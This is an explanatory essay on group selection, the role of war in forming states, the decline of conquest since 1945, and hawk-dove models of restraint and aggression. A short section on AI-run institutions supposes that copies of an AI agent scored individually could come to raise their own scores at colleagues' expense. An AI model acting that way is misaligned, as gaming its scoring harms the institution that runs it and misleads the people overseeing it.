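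The choice of method also affects who counts as an altruist. In a group of four, a cooperator in the example raises the group's share of cooperators by a quarter, which adds 0.125 to his own fitness, while the act of cooperating subtracts 0.1. He does better than if he had defected, but any defectors in his group do better still. Biologists who use kin selection call this self-interest, while those who compare members of the same group call it weak altruism. In a group of 100, he gains only 0.005, so cooperating lowers his fitness. States are far larger than that, so they need some other way to make cooperation benefit the cooperator.

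### How culture could keep groups different

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich argue that culture removes much of the classic objection. In their theory, cultural group selection, learned norms and institutions spread because groups that have them outcompete groups that do not. Migrants can adopt local customs even though they cannot change their genes, and if they tend to copy the majority, migration does less to make groups alike. Dialect and dress also help keep groups distinct by showing people whom to imitate.

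Groups do seem to differ more in culture than in genes. In 2009, Adrian Bell and colleagues compared answers to the World Values Survey with genetic data and found that *F* between neighbouring groups was about ten times larger for culture. Estimates of cultural *F* from other surveys range from just over 0.01 to more than 0.6, depending on the groups and the attitude. By the rule above, the benefit of a custom has to be about 100 times its cost at the low end of that range, while twice its cost is more than enough at the high end.

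These figures describe what people say they believe, which can differ from what they do. Smith mentions the Mukogodo of Kenya, whose stated norm is to prefer sons, although parents invest more in their daughters. Measurements of behaviour are rarer. Henrich says a study of 17 camps of Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania found that willingness to cooperate varied much more between camps than within them. Custom may not be the reason, because people who merely adjust to local conditions would also behave alike within a camp and differently between camps.

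The theory does not require people to imitate each other blindly, and experiments suggest that they don't. Smith reports that players in economic games often copy whoever earns most, and that this tends to reduce cooperation because the top earners are the most selfish. Claire El Mouden and colleagues argue that if following local custom regularly left people with fewer children, natural selection would favour more discerning learners.

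### Selection among stable equilibria

Boyd and Richerson's better argument relies on punishment. Suppose that cooperators in the two example groups start to fine defectors, and that the fine reduces a defector's fitness by 0.2 times the group's share of cooperators. In the first group, a defector's fitness drops from 1.4 to 1.24, which is below the cooperators' 1.3, so cooperation now spreads. The second group has few cooperators to impose fines, and a defector still does better than a cooperator, by 1.06 to 1.0. Cooperation spreads if more than 50% of a group cooperates and declines if less than 50% does. If nothing else intervenes, the first group ends up with only cooperators and the second with none.

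Each of these outcomes is a stable equilibrium, since a lone deviant in either group does worse than the rest of the group. Everyone within a group behaves the same way, so the within-group term of the Price equation is zero. But the cooperators' group has an average fitness of 1.4 and the defectors' group 1.0, so competition between the groups still has an effect. If the groups are equal in size, the overall share of cooperators rises from 50% to 58% in one generation. The classic objection does not apply, because cooperators no longer do worse than the people around them. Henrich complained that Pinker had skipped this case. In 2017 Boyd went further and said that cultural group selection is not about individually costly behaviour at all.

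Punishment can stabilise harmful customs as easily as useful ones. If everybody agrees that people must do *X* and punishes those who do not, "It is irrelevant whether *X* benefits the group or is socially destructive", as Boyd and Richerson put it in a passage that Smith quotes. Accidents of history would therefore leave groups with different rules, and competition between groups would then select among those rules. A rule could also persist although every member privately dislikes it, because each fears that the others would punish them for breaking it. In such a group, cooperation or belligerence could be a goal that nobody chose.

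The example leaves out the burden of punishing. If imposing fines is dangerous or takes time, people who cooperate but leave the punishment to others do best, and punishers become rarer. One solution is for people to punish those who fail to punish. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015) questions whether real people do this and argues that modest punishment of free riders can sustain a good deal of cooperation without competition among groups. Boyd answered that people evolved a readiness to enforce norms in small groups, where doing so benefited them, and that larger societies later made use of it.

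People do punish those who break norms. The Turkana, herders in northern Kenya, have no central authority, yet Sarah Mathew and Boyd found that their cattle raids involve an average of 315 men, most of them not close kin, and that warriors' peers punish cowardice. But people may still punish for their own advantage. Max Krasnow and colleagues ran experiments to test whether people punish anyone who breaks a norm or punish when it will bring them more cooperation later, and the results fitted the second explanation. Smith concludes that the evidence for a general urge to enforce norms is rather weak.

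A state does not need such an urge, because it can pay its police. Its members may then obey out of self-interest, and different states can still settle into different equilibria. So the argument from equilibria looks sounder than the psychological claims that usually accompany it.

### How fast groups replace one another in New Guinea

The theory also needs groups to fail often enough. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, tested this with records from New Guinea, where many small societies had fought one another without a state above them. They estimated how often groups had died out and used that rate to estimate that a custom that benefits groups would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most of them.

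At this pace, a custom takes roughly 20 to 40 generations to spread, counting 25 years per generation. For it to go from a tenth of all groups to nine-tenths in that time, the ratio of groups with the custom to groups without it has to grow by about 12% to 25% per generation. If groups with the custom never failed, roughly a tenth to a fifth of the other groups would have to disappear in each generation.

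A group could go extinct without everyone dying, since victors in such wars often absorbed the losers, which is enough to end a group's customs. But the test shows only that groups failed quickly enough for selection to be possible. Soltis and colleagues did not track the spread of any particular custom, and small societies in New Guinea may be a poor guide to empires with officials and written law.

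At the estimated rate, extinction could help explain the long history of states. Five to eleven such customs could have spread one after another in the roughly 5,500 years between the first states and 1500 CE, or more if several spread together. But armies and ministries often change within a decade, so extinction is too slow to explain most of what they do. Customs can spread much faster through imitation, or through migration as people leave badly run societies for better ones.

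### Institutions that somebody designed

Pinker's main complaint is that the word "selection" adds nothing to an ordinary history of how institutions spread. Natural selection impresses biologists because it produces the appearance of design from blind copying errors that accumulate over many generations. He finds nothing comparable in the rise of empires and religions, because leaders and reformers devise institutions on purpose. Advocates of group selection also measure success by territory or power rather than by number of copies, which is what natural selection increases. A single Roman Empire took over the ancient world, whereas natural selection would have required many generations of little Roman empires, each slightly different from its parent.

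Henrich replied that mathematical models of culture had never required blind variation or exact copying. Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book contains 38 models, 19 of which have continuously varying traits and no exact copying. Some early models also let people improve a custom by insight before passing it on, so these models can show what happens when insight is good and when it is mostly wrong.

Henrich has the stronger argument about design. Lewontin's conditions do not depend on where variation comes from. If two kings each plan a tax office carefully and one office ruins its kingdom, the planning does not explain why only the other office survives. But design does limit how much selection can explain. If every king could foresee which tax office would work, they would all build that one, and there would be no differences for war to act on.

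Pinker's point about counting copies also has an answer. When conquered provinces adopt the conqueror's institutions, as they can in the 2013 simulation, a single growing empire creates many copies of those institutions without producing any new empires.

The lack of descendants is a more serious problem, and critics have recently developed this objection. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) follows the biologist Daniel McShea in distinguishing three ways one variant can displace another. It can leave more offspring, grow larger, as an aspen clone does when it spreads across a hillside, or last longer. McShea holds that only reproduction builds complex adaptations, because it supplies many varied offspring for selection to act on repeatedly. Nejad Kourki judges that human societies mostly grow or persist, but he calls this judgement impressionistic because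 nobody has measured how often societies reproduce.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny makes a similar case about hunter-gatherers. Their communities had few rivals and lasted a long time, so group selection would have been slow. Yet they adapted fairly quickly to new conditions, so something faster must have been at work. He also doubts that there were suitable groups to select. People moved constantly between the small bands they lived in, and the larger groups that shared a language did not act as units. This second objection is weaker for states, which have borders, treasuries and armies.

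If McShea is right, war could have made an existing institution common but is unlikely to have built a complicated one piece by piece. Competition among armies might spread a rule such as promotion for winning engagements, which a single general can introduce quickly. People would have to design most of a civil service, and war would at most determine which designs lasted.

Proponents of cultural group selection have also made more modest claims under criticism. Tooby and Cosmides (2016), commenting on a defence of the theory, pointed out that its proponents called it "essential" to explaining human cooperation in their title, but in their conclusion asked only that readers take it seriously as a basic explanation. Tooby and Cosmides agreed that cultural group selection was possible. Its proponents admit that they cannot yet say how much it contributed compared with kinship or reciprocity.

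### Rules that members make for themselves

People may also build cooperative institutions because they want them. Manvir Singh and colleagues argue that self-interested people create rules by trying to enforce what suits them, so a rule's content depends on how much their interests overlap and who has the power to enforce it. A village may require every man to help defend it because each man wants the others to turn up. Pinker argues, more cynically, that people promote norms of self-sacrifice that they mean to apply to everyone but themselves.

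Smith takes a well-documented case from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s the Turkish fishing village of Alanya was exhausting its fishing grounds. After a decade of trial and error, the villagers settled on a system of fishing rights that made cheating easy to detect. They did not copy a more successful village, and no rival threatened them. Elsewhere, communities let people who catch offenders keep the fines, which makes enforcement worth the trouble. Models by Simon Powers and Laurent Lehmann show that people can build such institutions from nothing through voluntary contributions.

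Smith therefore prefers this account of where cooperative institutions come from, but he does not think it rules out competition between groups. Ostrom also described how water users in California negotiated rules for sharing groundwater, and neighbouring districts later borrowed the rules. Self-interest explains how the rules arose, and the borrowing could count as cultural group selection.

Smith also cites a survey of 60 cultures, which found that much the same things counted as moral everywhere, including helping kin, returning favours and being brave. This is a problem for the idea that punishment can stabilise any custom, because groups should then have ended up with very different codes. Defenders can reply that groups with destructive codes have already died out. The survey can't show which side is right, because it covers only living cultures and leaves out the societies that failed.

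Records of how practices spread are more informative. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* (2017) looks at rival gangs of lobster fishers. It contrasts radio antennas, which neighbours can see on a boat and imitate, with good bookkeeping, which they can't see but which might still become common if gangs without it tended to fail. The study counts both as cultural group selection. This definition is broad, and Pinker would presumably say it covers most of economic history.

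Whether an institution's goals were unchosen depends heavily on who made its rules. If a warrior class created an aggressive army because war brought its members land and offices, then some people chose the aggression, even if most of the population suffered from it. Group selection might explain why such armies became common, but it would not show that nobody wanted them.

### Institutions whose parts are software

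Smith separates a custom's effect on how many children people have from its effect on how many others adopt it. These effects often differ. When a firm fails, its methods may disappear, but its employees find other jobs and have as many children as before. Software has no children, so its success can only mean that more copies run or more institutions use it.

The classic objection to group selection is that members who make sacrifices for their group leave fewer offspring than members who do not. This objection loses its usual basis when the members are identical copies of an AI agent. Suppose a defence ministry runs 1,000 such copies to handle supply requests, and some of them give up computing time to help the rest. They do not leave fewer offspring as a result, because the ministry decides how many copies to run. Because the copies are identical, the within-group selection term is zero,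 and no conformity or punishment is needed to keep it there.

The objection could apply again if the ministry scored each agent separately and replaced the low scorers with altered copies of the high scorers. Pilgrim and colleagues' experimental market replaced bankrupt agents in much this way. In the ministry, an agent that raised its own score at its colleagues' expense would multiply, and cooperation could decline as it does in the example, even if no agent had an interest in reproducing.

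El Mouden's argument about discerning learners does not apply to AI agents, because it relies on natural selection protecting people from harmful customs. Software has no such protection unless its developers provide it. Singh's argument applies mainly to the people involved, such as ministers, commanders and suppliers, because agents without interests of their own have nothing to bargain for. Those people may write the rules that the agents follow. An agent with its own aims would be another party to the bargain, and its planning would be a separate cause of what the institution did.

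Pinker's objection about design applies even more strongly to AI-run institutions. Engineers build these systems for a purpose and officials choose among them, so many institutions may share a habit because somebody wanted it. Yet Pinker accepts that genetic algorithms, which copy pieces of code with random errors and keep the ones that perform best, are natural selection in the full sense. A population of agents that changed in this way would meet a standard that he thinks no empire has met.

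There are also still few competing groups, because a defence ministry that runs many copies of an agent is still one ministry with a handful of rivals. Widespread copying can even weaken selection among institutions. If one supplier sells the same system to every army, the armies no longer differ in that respect, and the covariance in the Price equation is zero. War between those armies could not then select for or against the system's behaviour, although competition among suppliers might already have done so.

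## Are modern states still selected by war?

Selection among states depends on how often they fail and on whether their institutions affect which ones fail. Europe since about 1500 is better documented than New Guinea, with mapped borders and hundreds of dated wars, and political scientists have used this record to estimate how much war contributed to the formation of today's states. Very few states have disappeared since 1945, so if war still selects among states, it must do so mostly without eliminating them.

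### How war was supposed to build states

The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote in 1975 that "war made the state, and the state made war." *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) divides his theory into an internal and an external part. In the internal part, poor roads kept medieval kings from defending their realms from the centre, so they left much of the fighting to vassals, who in return took revenue from the people on their land. As armies grew and artillery became more expensive, kings needed more money than this arrangement gave them, and they gradually sent their own officials to collect taxes. Tilly thought that nobody had designed the resulting treasuries and central administrations, which grew out of kings' efforts to pay for the next campaign. This part of the theory doesn't need selection, since any king could see that war was expensive and respond.

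Selection happens through war with other states. A state that wins land can tax it, pay for a larger army and win again, while the losers shrink and become easier targets. Tilly estimated that the number of states in Europe fell from about 200 in 1500 to as few as 25 in 1918.

Kenneth Waltz gave a more general version in his *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States have no higher government to protect them, so a state that neglects its defences, or lets a neighbour grow too strong, risks losing territory or independence. Other states notice and avoid the same mistake. Waltz therefore expected states to behave more and more alike, whatever their rulers believed. They would arm themselves and copy the strongest army, which he called internal balancing, or form alliances, which he called external balancing. Balancing also slows Tilly's process, because states combine against whichever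 one is growing fastest. Europe never became a single empire, although ancient China did.

Waltz compared states to firms in a market, but he knew that states die much less often. About half of all publicly traded companies disappear within a decade or so, many of them through mergers. Waltz would have bet on Uganda over Ford to still exist in a century. Because states die so rarely, his theory relies mainly on fear and imitation to explain their behavior.

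The political scientist Allan Dafoe applied similar reasoning to technology in 2015, under the name "military-economic adaptationism". Historians who study a single invention usually find that engineers, officials and users had real choices, and that politics or accident decided the outcome. Dafoe accepted this but argued that, over decades and across many societies, military and economic competition penalises choices that weaken a society, which narrows the range of technologies that remain in use. On this theory, people have the most freedom to choose where rivals are weak or distant, or where several designs work about equally well.

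The threat of conquest can be enough to change a state, as it was in Japan. After the Tokugawa family ended the country's civil wars in the early 1600s, its government restricted gunmaking, and for two centuries no foreign army tested that decision. American warships arrived in 1853. Within twenty years the government had fallen and its successor was conscripting an army on European lines, though no foreign power had conquered Japan.

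### Rich cities and large states

Medieval Europe had alternatives to the territorial state, including city-states such as Venice and leagues of towns such as the Hansa, which traded across the Baltic and the North Sea. The political scientist Hendrik Spruyt asked why these eventually lost out. They had money. Abramson (2017) notes in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* that fifteenth-century Venice had 60% more revenue than France and more than twice as much as England or Spain. Before mass conscription, those with money could hire an army by the season from German and Italian captains. In 1385 the Swabian league of towns raised more than 12,000 infantry.

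The leagues lacked a way to make their members contribute. The Hansa could expel a town that refused to pay but could not tax it, and when the league fought Denmark in 1360, some members stayed out. The Swabian league needed about forty commissioners to consent to each manoeuvre, and in 1388 it lost the battle of Döffingen to a smaller force. Spruyt, in *War, Trade, and State Formation*, observes that scholars of the modern state have focused on its capacity to draw on society's resources and use force. A league had plenty of resources, but each town could leave the burden to the others, just as a cowardly warrior can leave the fighting to the rest of his village.

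If compulsion was the advantage, war could have selected for it. But Spruyt thought Tilly relied too heavily on war, since weak states often survived through alliances and bargaining. He also argued in a 1994 book that sovereign rulers preferred to deal with other sovereign rulers, who could make their subjects keep an agreement. A league that could not bind its members was a poor treaty partner, so it could lose out to sovereign states without being defeated in war.

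### What the borders show

Abramson used data on European states from 1100 to 1790 to test the theory that war selected for large states. He counted a territory as a state if no foreign power occupied it, it could levy taxes, and it did not share an executive with another territory. The data therefore include free cities, abbeys and the many small counties that German princes created by dividing land among their sons.

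The average state more than doubled in size between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometres. A few very large states account for that rise, while the median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 300 in 1790. Large states were also more likely to disappear. Among states that had already lasted a century, one at the seventy-fifth percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the twenty-fifth. The pattern held during the "military revolution", when siege artillery and bigger armies are supposed to have made small states unviable.

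Abramson attributes the size of states mainly to trade. Small states multiplied in an arc from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy, where rich towns could resist kings, and large states formed where towns were few. Because independence may also have helped towns to grow, he used random shifts in temperature, which politics could not affect, to isolate the effect of towns. These shifts made some regions better for growing wheat and so able to support larger towns. More and smaller states formed in those regions.

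Cederman and colleagues reached a different answer using largely the same maps. They added a list of 346 wars between states and covered 1490 to 1790. For each five-year period, they checked whether each pair of states had fought and whether one had taken land from the other. States gained much more land in war than in peace, especially from smaller opponents, and those that had conquered a lot tended to conquer more. Prussia and Russia grew mostly through war. France gained slightly more land in peace than in war, and the Habsburgs acquired most of their core lands by marriage and bargaining before they took large territories from the Ottomans.

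The two studies disagree partly because they measure size differently. Cederman and colleagues used the chance that two random points in Europe belong to the same state, which is

*C* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …,

where each *s* is one state's share of the total area. *C* rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790, while the number of states only fell from 263 to 215. Suppose that ten states each hold a tenth of a continent, so that *C* is 0.10. Some centuries later, three states hold 30% each and five hold 2% each. *C* is now 0.27 and the mean share has risen from 10% to 12.5%, yet the median has dropped from 10% to 2%. A study of typical states would report that they had shrunk, and a study of territory would report that it had become concentrated. Both would be right.

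Abramson also pooled all state deaths, while Cederman and colleagues separated wartime deaths from peacetime ones and found that small states died more often in wartime and large states in peacetime. Dynastic unions ended many states without a battle, so pooling all deaths makes large states look fragile and hides the effect of war.

The strict version of Tilly's theory, in which war eliminates small states, therefore fails for the period before the French Revolution. A weaker version, in which war brought a growing share of Europe's land under a few states that fought often, is well supported. Land may be a better measure of how institutions spread than the number of states, since conquered provinces can take on the conqueror's institutions.

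Neither study measures institutions, so their results can't separate selection from consolidation. Cederman and colleagues suggest that success also brought better methods, but their examples are of states learning from rivals. Prussia copied how Sweden had lived off conquered land during the Thirty Years' War, and Peter the Great remodelled the Russian army after fighting the Swedes. They also concede that war and expansion caused each other, and that it is hard to see how any method could isolate one direction. When they compared each state only with its own past, the effect of earlier conquests on later ones became too small to distinguish from zero, although it persisted when they compared pairs of states.

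The results are also specific to Europe. Cederman and colleagues cite Huang and Kang, who find that emulation and learning created the states of East Asia in the first millennium, and Dincecco, Fenske and Onorato, who find that war in Africa produced states that taxed effectively but had a lot of internal conflict.

### Fewer states die

Territorial concentration in Europe stayed above 0.3 through the nineteenth century and peaked at about 0.37 during the Second World War. By the time the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had broken up, it had fallen to 0.17, about its level in the early 1600s, so the process that Tilly described had stopped or reversed.

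The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. According to Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of student notes on her 2004 article, 50 of 202 states died between 1816 and 2003, most of them violently. She found that violent deaths virtually ceased after 1945.

A rough calculation shows how much selection by war has slowed since 1945. Suppose that 40 states died violently in the 130 years before then, out of about 60 at any one time. Each state's risk was then about 0.5% a year, or 12% per 25-year generation, which is close to the rate that the New Guinea estimates imply. For the years since 1945, one might count South Vietnam in 1975, Kuwait in 1990, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. Four deaths in 75 years among about 150 states give a risk of less than 1% per generation. If a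 tenth of states had an institution that protected them completely, elimination alone would raise that share to nine-tenths in about 860 years at the earlier rate and about 12,000 years at the later one.

Even these figures overstate selection by war, because using them to measure it assumes that institutions determine which states die. Fazal's *State Death* finds that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were the most vulnerable, and her 2004 article found only a tenuous link between power and survival. A successor cannot inherit a safer location, so if location determines which states die, conquest resembles the random removal of agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, which gives no institution an advantage.

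Poland shows how hard it is to separate the effects of location and government on a state's survival. It lay between Prussia, Russia and the Habsburg lands, and these neighbours partitioned it out of existence between 1772 and 1795. Its army was small because a single deputy could block legislation in its parliament. Either better government or a safer location, such as an island, might have saved it.

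### Why conquest declined

In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), Fazal attributes the drop in conquest after the Second World War mainly to a norm against it. Governments came to regard seizing another state's territory as illegitimate, and the United States used its power to uphold the norm. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months. Fazal counts the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, but they fit the norm in one respect, since the United States toppled both regimes without changing the borders.

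The timing fits other explanations as well. Nationalism has made conquered people harder to govern. Economic development may have changed what states fight over, because a conqueror can seize a wheat field more easily than a software industry. Nuclear weapons deter attacks on the states that have them and on their allies, but that can't explain why so many unprotected small states have survived.

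One way to separate these causes is to look at places the norm does not cover. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) compares recognised states with "territorial contenders", which govern territory whether or not other states recognise them. Nagorno-Karabakh, a recent case, had governed itself for about thirty years without international recognition when Azerbaijan took it by force in 2023, and nearly all its inhabitants fled. They were well-armed nationalists, so nationalism alone does not prevent conquest, but a single case cannot establish that recognition would have saved them.

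How long the lull lasts depends on what caused it. Fazal warned that the norm against conquest could erode if American power or preferences shifted. In an interview with E-International Relations, she described Russia's seizure of Crimea as "chipping away at the norm", and *The Return of Conquest?* treats the full invasion of Ukraine in 2022 as the norm's most serious test since 1945. Cederman and colleagues draw some reassurance from how little land Russia gained for its effort. If nationalism and economic change were the main causes of the lull, states should rarely be eliminated even if the norm fails.

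States still take small pieces of land. *Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* finds that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, while attempts to seize parts of them remained much more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then occupied large territories. Now they more often seize a small, thinly populated area without a garrison and hope that the owner will not fight for it. The study concludes that states avoid the risk of war more than they avoid changing borders. This matters for selection because the victim usually survives, along with its ministries, its army and whatever weakness invited the attack.

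### Selection without state death

The political scientist Jason Sharman doubts that war ever selected states effectively. He argues that states die too rarely for elimination to have much effect, and that governments learn too poorly from war for imitation to make up the difference, because wars are infrequent, each victory has many possible causes, and conditions have often changed by the next war. In *Sovereignty at the Extremes* (2016), he points to the smallest states, which have multiplied and survived in a permissive international system. Tuvalu, for example, has about 10,000 people and no army, and Waltz's theory implies that it should have been punished or changed its behaviour by now.

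Armies have often learned the wrong lessons from war. European officers who observed the war between Russia and Japan in 1904 and 1905 saw trenches, machine guns and terrible losses. Many of them still concluded that determined infantry could take a defended position, because the Japanese often had, and their armies attacked on that principle in 1914. After Prussia defeated France in 1871, armies around the world copied its general staff, and the United States Army also copied its spiked dress helmet, which had not helped Prussia win.

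The helmet example supports Sharman's point about learning, but the general staff example weakens his conclusion, because the useful practice spread along with the useless one. Careless imitation can still be fast. If a fifth of the states without a practice adopt it each decade, its share of states rises from a tenth to nine-tenths in about a century, whereas elimination at the recent rate would take 12,000 years. The pressure on any particular practice is weaker than this speed suggests, because states also copy for reasons unrelated to war. Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman argued in 1996 that governments acquire some advanced weapons partly as a mark of modern statehood. Imitation today is therefore strong enough to change how most armies are organised within a few generations, but it favours what looks successful, which may differ from what wins wars.

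Defeat can also bring down a government without killing the state. Argentina's ruling generals seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and their regime collapsed after losing them. Governments fall this way much more often than states die, and fear of it gives leaders a reason to prepare for war. But a new government usually keeps the old ministries and most of their staff, so this kind of selection is fairly strong on leaders and their policies but weak on ministries. It reaches institutions when the victor dissolves them, as the Allies did with the German and Japanese armed forces after 1945 and the United States did with the Iraqi army in 2003. Defeat may also leave the state weaker. Schenoni argues in *Bringing War Back In* that defeated states can be rebuilt only if they face new external threats, and that wars which both winners and losers survive have contradictory effects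 on state building. A weakened loser stays in the population instead of making room for a stronger rival.

Arms purchases apply the strongest selection pressure, though mostly to weapons rather than to states. Azerbaijan used Turkish Bayraktar drones with great success against Armenian forces in 2020, and their manufacturer has since sold them to more than two dozen countries. Buyers in many countries saw how the drones performed in one short war, and sales of a successful design help fund the next one. The buyers chose the drone knowingly, and each kept its own defense ministry and promotion rules. But a weapon comes with training, maintenance contracts and software that shape how an army fights, and few buyers can examine all of it before they order. A military AI system could spread in the same way, and its patterns of behavior would then reach many armies within a few years, even if no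 state fell.

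## Does competition favour aggression or restraint?

A practice that spreads among armies may make them quicker or slower to fight. Competition need not favour aggression, since many animals fight their rivals with restraint. Male deer lock antlers and push until the weaker one gives way, usually without serious injury. Biologists used to explain this by the good of the species. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, quotes Julian Huxley's view that using dangerous weapons "would militate against the survival of the species". That explanation requires group selection. In 1973 Maynard Smith and George Price showed that restraint can evolve because it benefits the individuals that use it.

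### The hawk-dove game

In their best-known model, two contestants meet over a prize worth *V*. A hawk attacks and fights until it wins or suffers an injury. A dove shares the prize with another dove but retreats from a hawk. When two hawks fight, each has an even chance of losing, and the loser's injury costs *C*. The average payoffs are:

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a hawk | (*V* − *C*)/2 | *V* |
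| Payoff to a dove | 0 | *V*/2 |

For animals, the payoffs stand for offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) notes that the prize needs another meaning when people apply the game to culture. For armies, the prize could be land or a larger budget, as long as winning it makes an army's methods more likely to last or be copied.

Let *h* be the share of hawks. A hawk's average payoff is then (1 − *h*)*V* + *h*(*V* − *C*)/2, and a dove's is (1 − *h*)*V*/2. Hawks spread while they do better than doves and decline while they do worse, so their share settles where the two payoffs are equal:

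*h* = *V*/*C*, if *V* is less than *C*.

The average payoff is then (1 − *V*/*C*) × *V*/2. If the prize is worth more than an injury costs, everyone ends up a hawk. With a prize of 20, the results for three different costs are:

| Cost of losing a fight | Share of hawks | Meetings that become fights | Injury cost per meeting | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 4% | 4 | 8 |
| 25 | 80% | 64% | 16 | 2 |
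| 10 | 100% | 100% | 10 | 5 |

When the harm from losing a fight falls from 100 to 25, each injury does a quarter of the harm, but there are sixteen times as many fights. *Rapid environmental change in games* (Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) shows that making fights less harmful lowers the average payoff as long as the prize is worth less than the harm from an injury. Once everyone is a hawk, milder injuries only reduce the total harm, as in the last row.

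A bigger prize can also leave players no better off on average, because losses from the extra fighting cancel the gain. If losing a fight subtracts 100 from a player's payoff and the prize rises from 20 to 80, the share of hawks rises from 20% to 80% and the average payoff stays at 8.

Aggression can spread faster when contestants can change their behaviour. Suppose a fifth of armies always attack (hawks) and the rest never do (doves). If the damage from losing a fight falls from 100 to 25, the average payoff at first rises from 8 to 9.5. Hawks now average 15.5 while doves still average 8, so hawks spread until they make up 80% of armies. If armies could notice the change and adjust, the share attacking could reach 80% at once.

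### Retaliation and conventions

The 1973 paper's main result was that selection can favour retaliation, which means fighting in the harmless way but escalating if the opponent does. With a prize of 20, retaliators who meet each other average 10, the same as doves. A hawk among retaliators has to fight every time, so it averages −40 if the penalty for losing is 100, and 5 if the penalty is only 10. It does worse than the retaliators in both cases, even though the smaller penalty would turn a population of hawks and doves entirely into hawks.

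This kind of deterrence needs enough members who will retaliate. While nobody attacks, doves do as well as retaliators, so their number can drift upwards by chance. A lone hawk profits once retaliators make up less than *V*/(*V* + *C*) of the population. With a prize (*V*) of 20, that threshold is about 17% if the loser of a fight loses 100 (*C*) and 44% if it loses 25, so a population can include fewer doves and stay peaceful when losing a fight does less harm. Retaliators may also mistake an accident for an attack and fight each other although neither wanted to.

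Contestants can also avoid fights by following a convention, such as letting whoever arrived first keep the prize. Maynard Smith proved that such a rule can be stable even if arriving first gives no advantage in a fight. If everyone in the hawk-dove game fights when they arrive first and retreats when they arrive second, and each arrives first half the time, they average 10 points. A hawk that ignores the rule and always fights averages −10 if the loser of a fight loses 100 points, and 8.75 if the loser loses 25. Ignoring the rule does better than following it only if the loser loses less than 20 points, the value of the prize.

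The norm against conquest resembles a convention that favours owners over newcomers, because it leaves territory with the state that already holds it. Mathematically, a rule that owners must give way to newcomers would be just as stable. Whichever rule is established first will persist, so a peaceful convention may have come from history or from somebody's decision, with selection only keeping it in place.

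### Whose costs would automation lower?

Weapons and armour also change, and they affect how much harm the loser of a fight suffers. *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games* (Király, Varga and colleagues, 2024) models fighting ability, and with it the harm from injury, as evolving slowly while behaviour adjusts quickly. In the model, the share of hawks multiplied by the harm from injury always equals the value of the prize. In the example above, 20% of 100 and 80% of 25 both equal 20. If losing becomes half as harmful, the share of hawks doubles, and a meeting is four times as likely to become a fight.

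Automation could make war more or less likely, depending on which of its harms reach the people who decide. A government that sends drones loses fewer soldiers and has fewer bereaved families to answer to. But the drones may do little to protect its cities from missiles, its trade from sanctions or its leaders from a coup after a defeat. Automation could also increase some harms. An army that depends on a few satellites and data centres gives its enemy valuable targets, and cheap drones can help a weak country resist a strong one that would once have got its way without a fight. Automation therefore seems more likely to encourage border skirmishes, where soldiers' deaths are much of the harm, than wars between nuclear powers.

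A loss also hurts more when a contestant has little to begin with. *The promotion of cooperation by the poor in dynamic chicken games* adds players' wealth to the hawk-dove game. In this model, poorer players do better as doves even when the prize is worth more than a fight costs. Cheap machines could weaken this reason for caution if a small state could soon replace the ones it lost.

Automation may weaken another restraint, the need for willing soldiers. *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies* (Pandit, Pradhan and van Schaik, 2017) assumes that men join an attack only if they expect to gain from it, and defend their group only if they expect to lose by its defeat. In an unequal group, most men have little to defend. If each man takes a tenth of what the men above him have left, the top man in a group of 100 gets 10% of the resources and the fiftieth gets 0.06%. Low-ranking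 men may even be better off if a more equal group conquers and absorbs them. Other things being equal, egalitarian groups are therefore more likely to defeat despotic ones, even when the despotic ones are stronger.

The model covers only small societies without professional armies. States can conscript people who have nothing to gain, but conscripts can desert or fight badly. A ruler with enough machines could keep nearly all of the prize and still have an army that fights.

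### Hostility that benefits the group

War can spread belligerence even when the fighters lose more than they gain, if it benefits their group enough. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) simulated 20 groups of hunter-gatherers, each with 26 members per generation. Some members are altruists, who help their group at a loss to themselves. Some are parochial: they are hostile to outsiders and miss the benefits of peaceful contact with other groups. Only members who are both altruistic and parochial fight, and 14% of the fighters on each side die in every war.

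Groups meet in pairs once a generation. The chance that a meeting is hostile is 1 minus the product of the two groups' tolerant shares, so two groups that are each 90% tolerant have a 19% chance of a hostile meeting. The chance that a hostile meeting leads to war is the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other are fighters, that chance is 20%, and if the shares are equal, there is no war. In a war, the stronger group either wins or draws. If it wins, half of the surviving losers also die, and the winners' offspring take their places.

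The simulated population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of people are parochial altruists and 24% of meetings are hostile. In the warlike state, two-thirds are parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. Chance can move the population from either state to the other, sometimes within 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Neither altruism nor parochialism can spread without the other. Wars are most frequent when 40% to 70% of people are parochial altruists, because the groups then differ most. When nearly everyone is a parochial altruist, the groups are evenly matched and fight less.

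Larger groups and more migration weaken the effect because they make groups more alike. Very high death rates among fighters also weaken it, while heavier losses for the defeated side strengthen it. The warlike state does not require extreme violence, since war in that state kills 3.6% of the population in each generation, less than a third of an estimate for early humans based on archaeology and ethnography.

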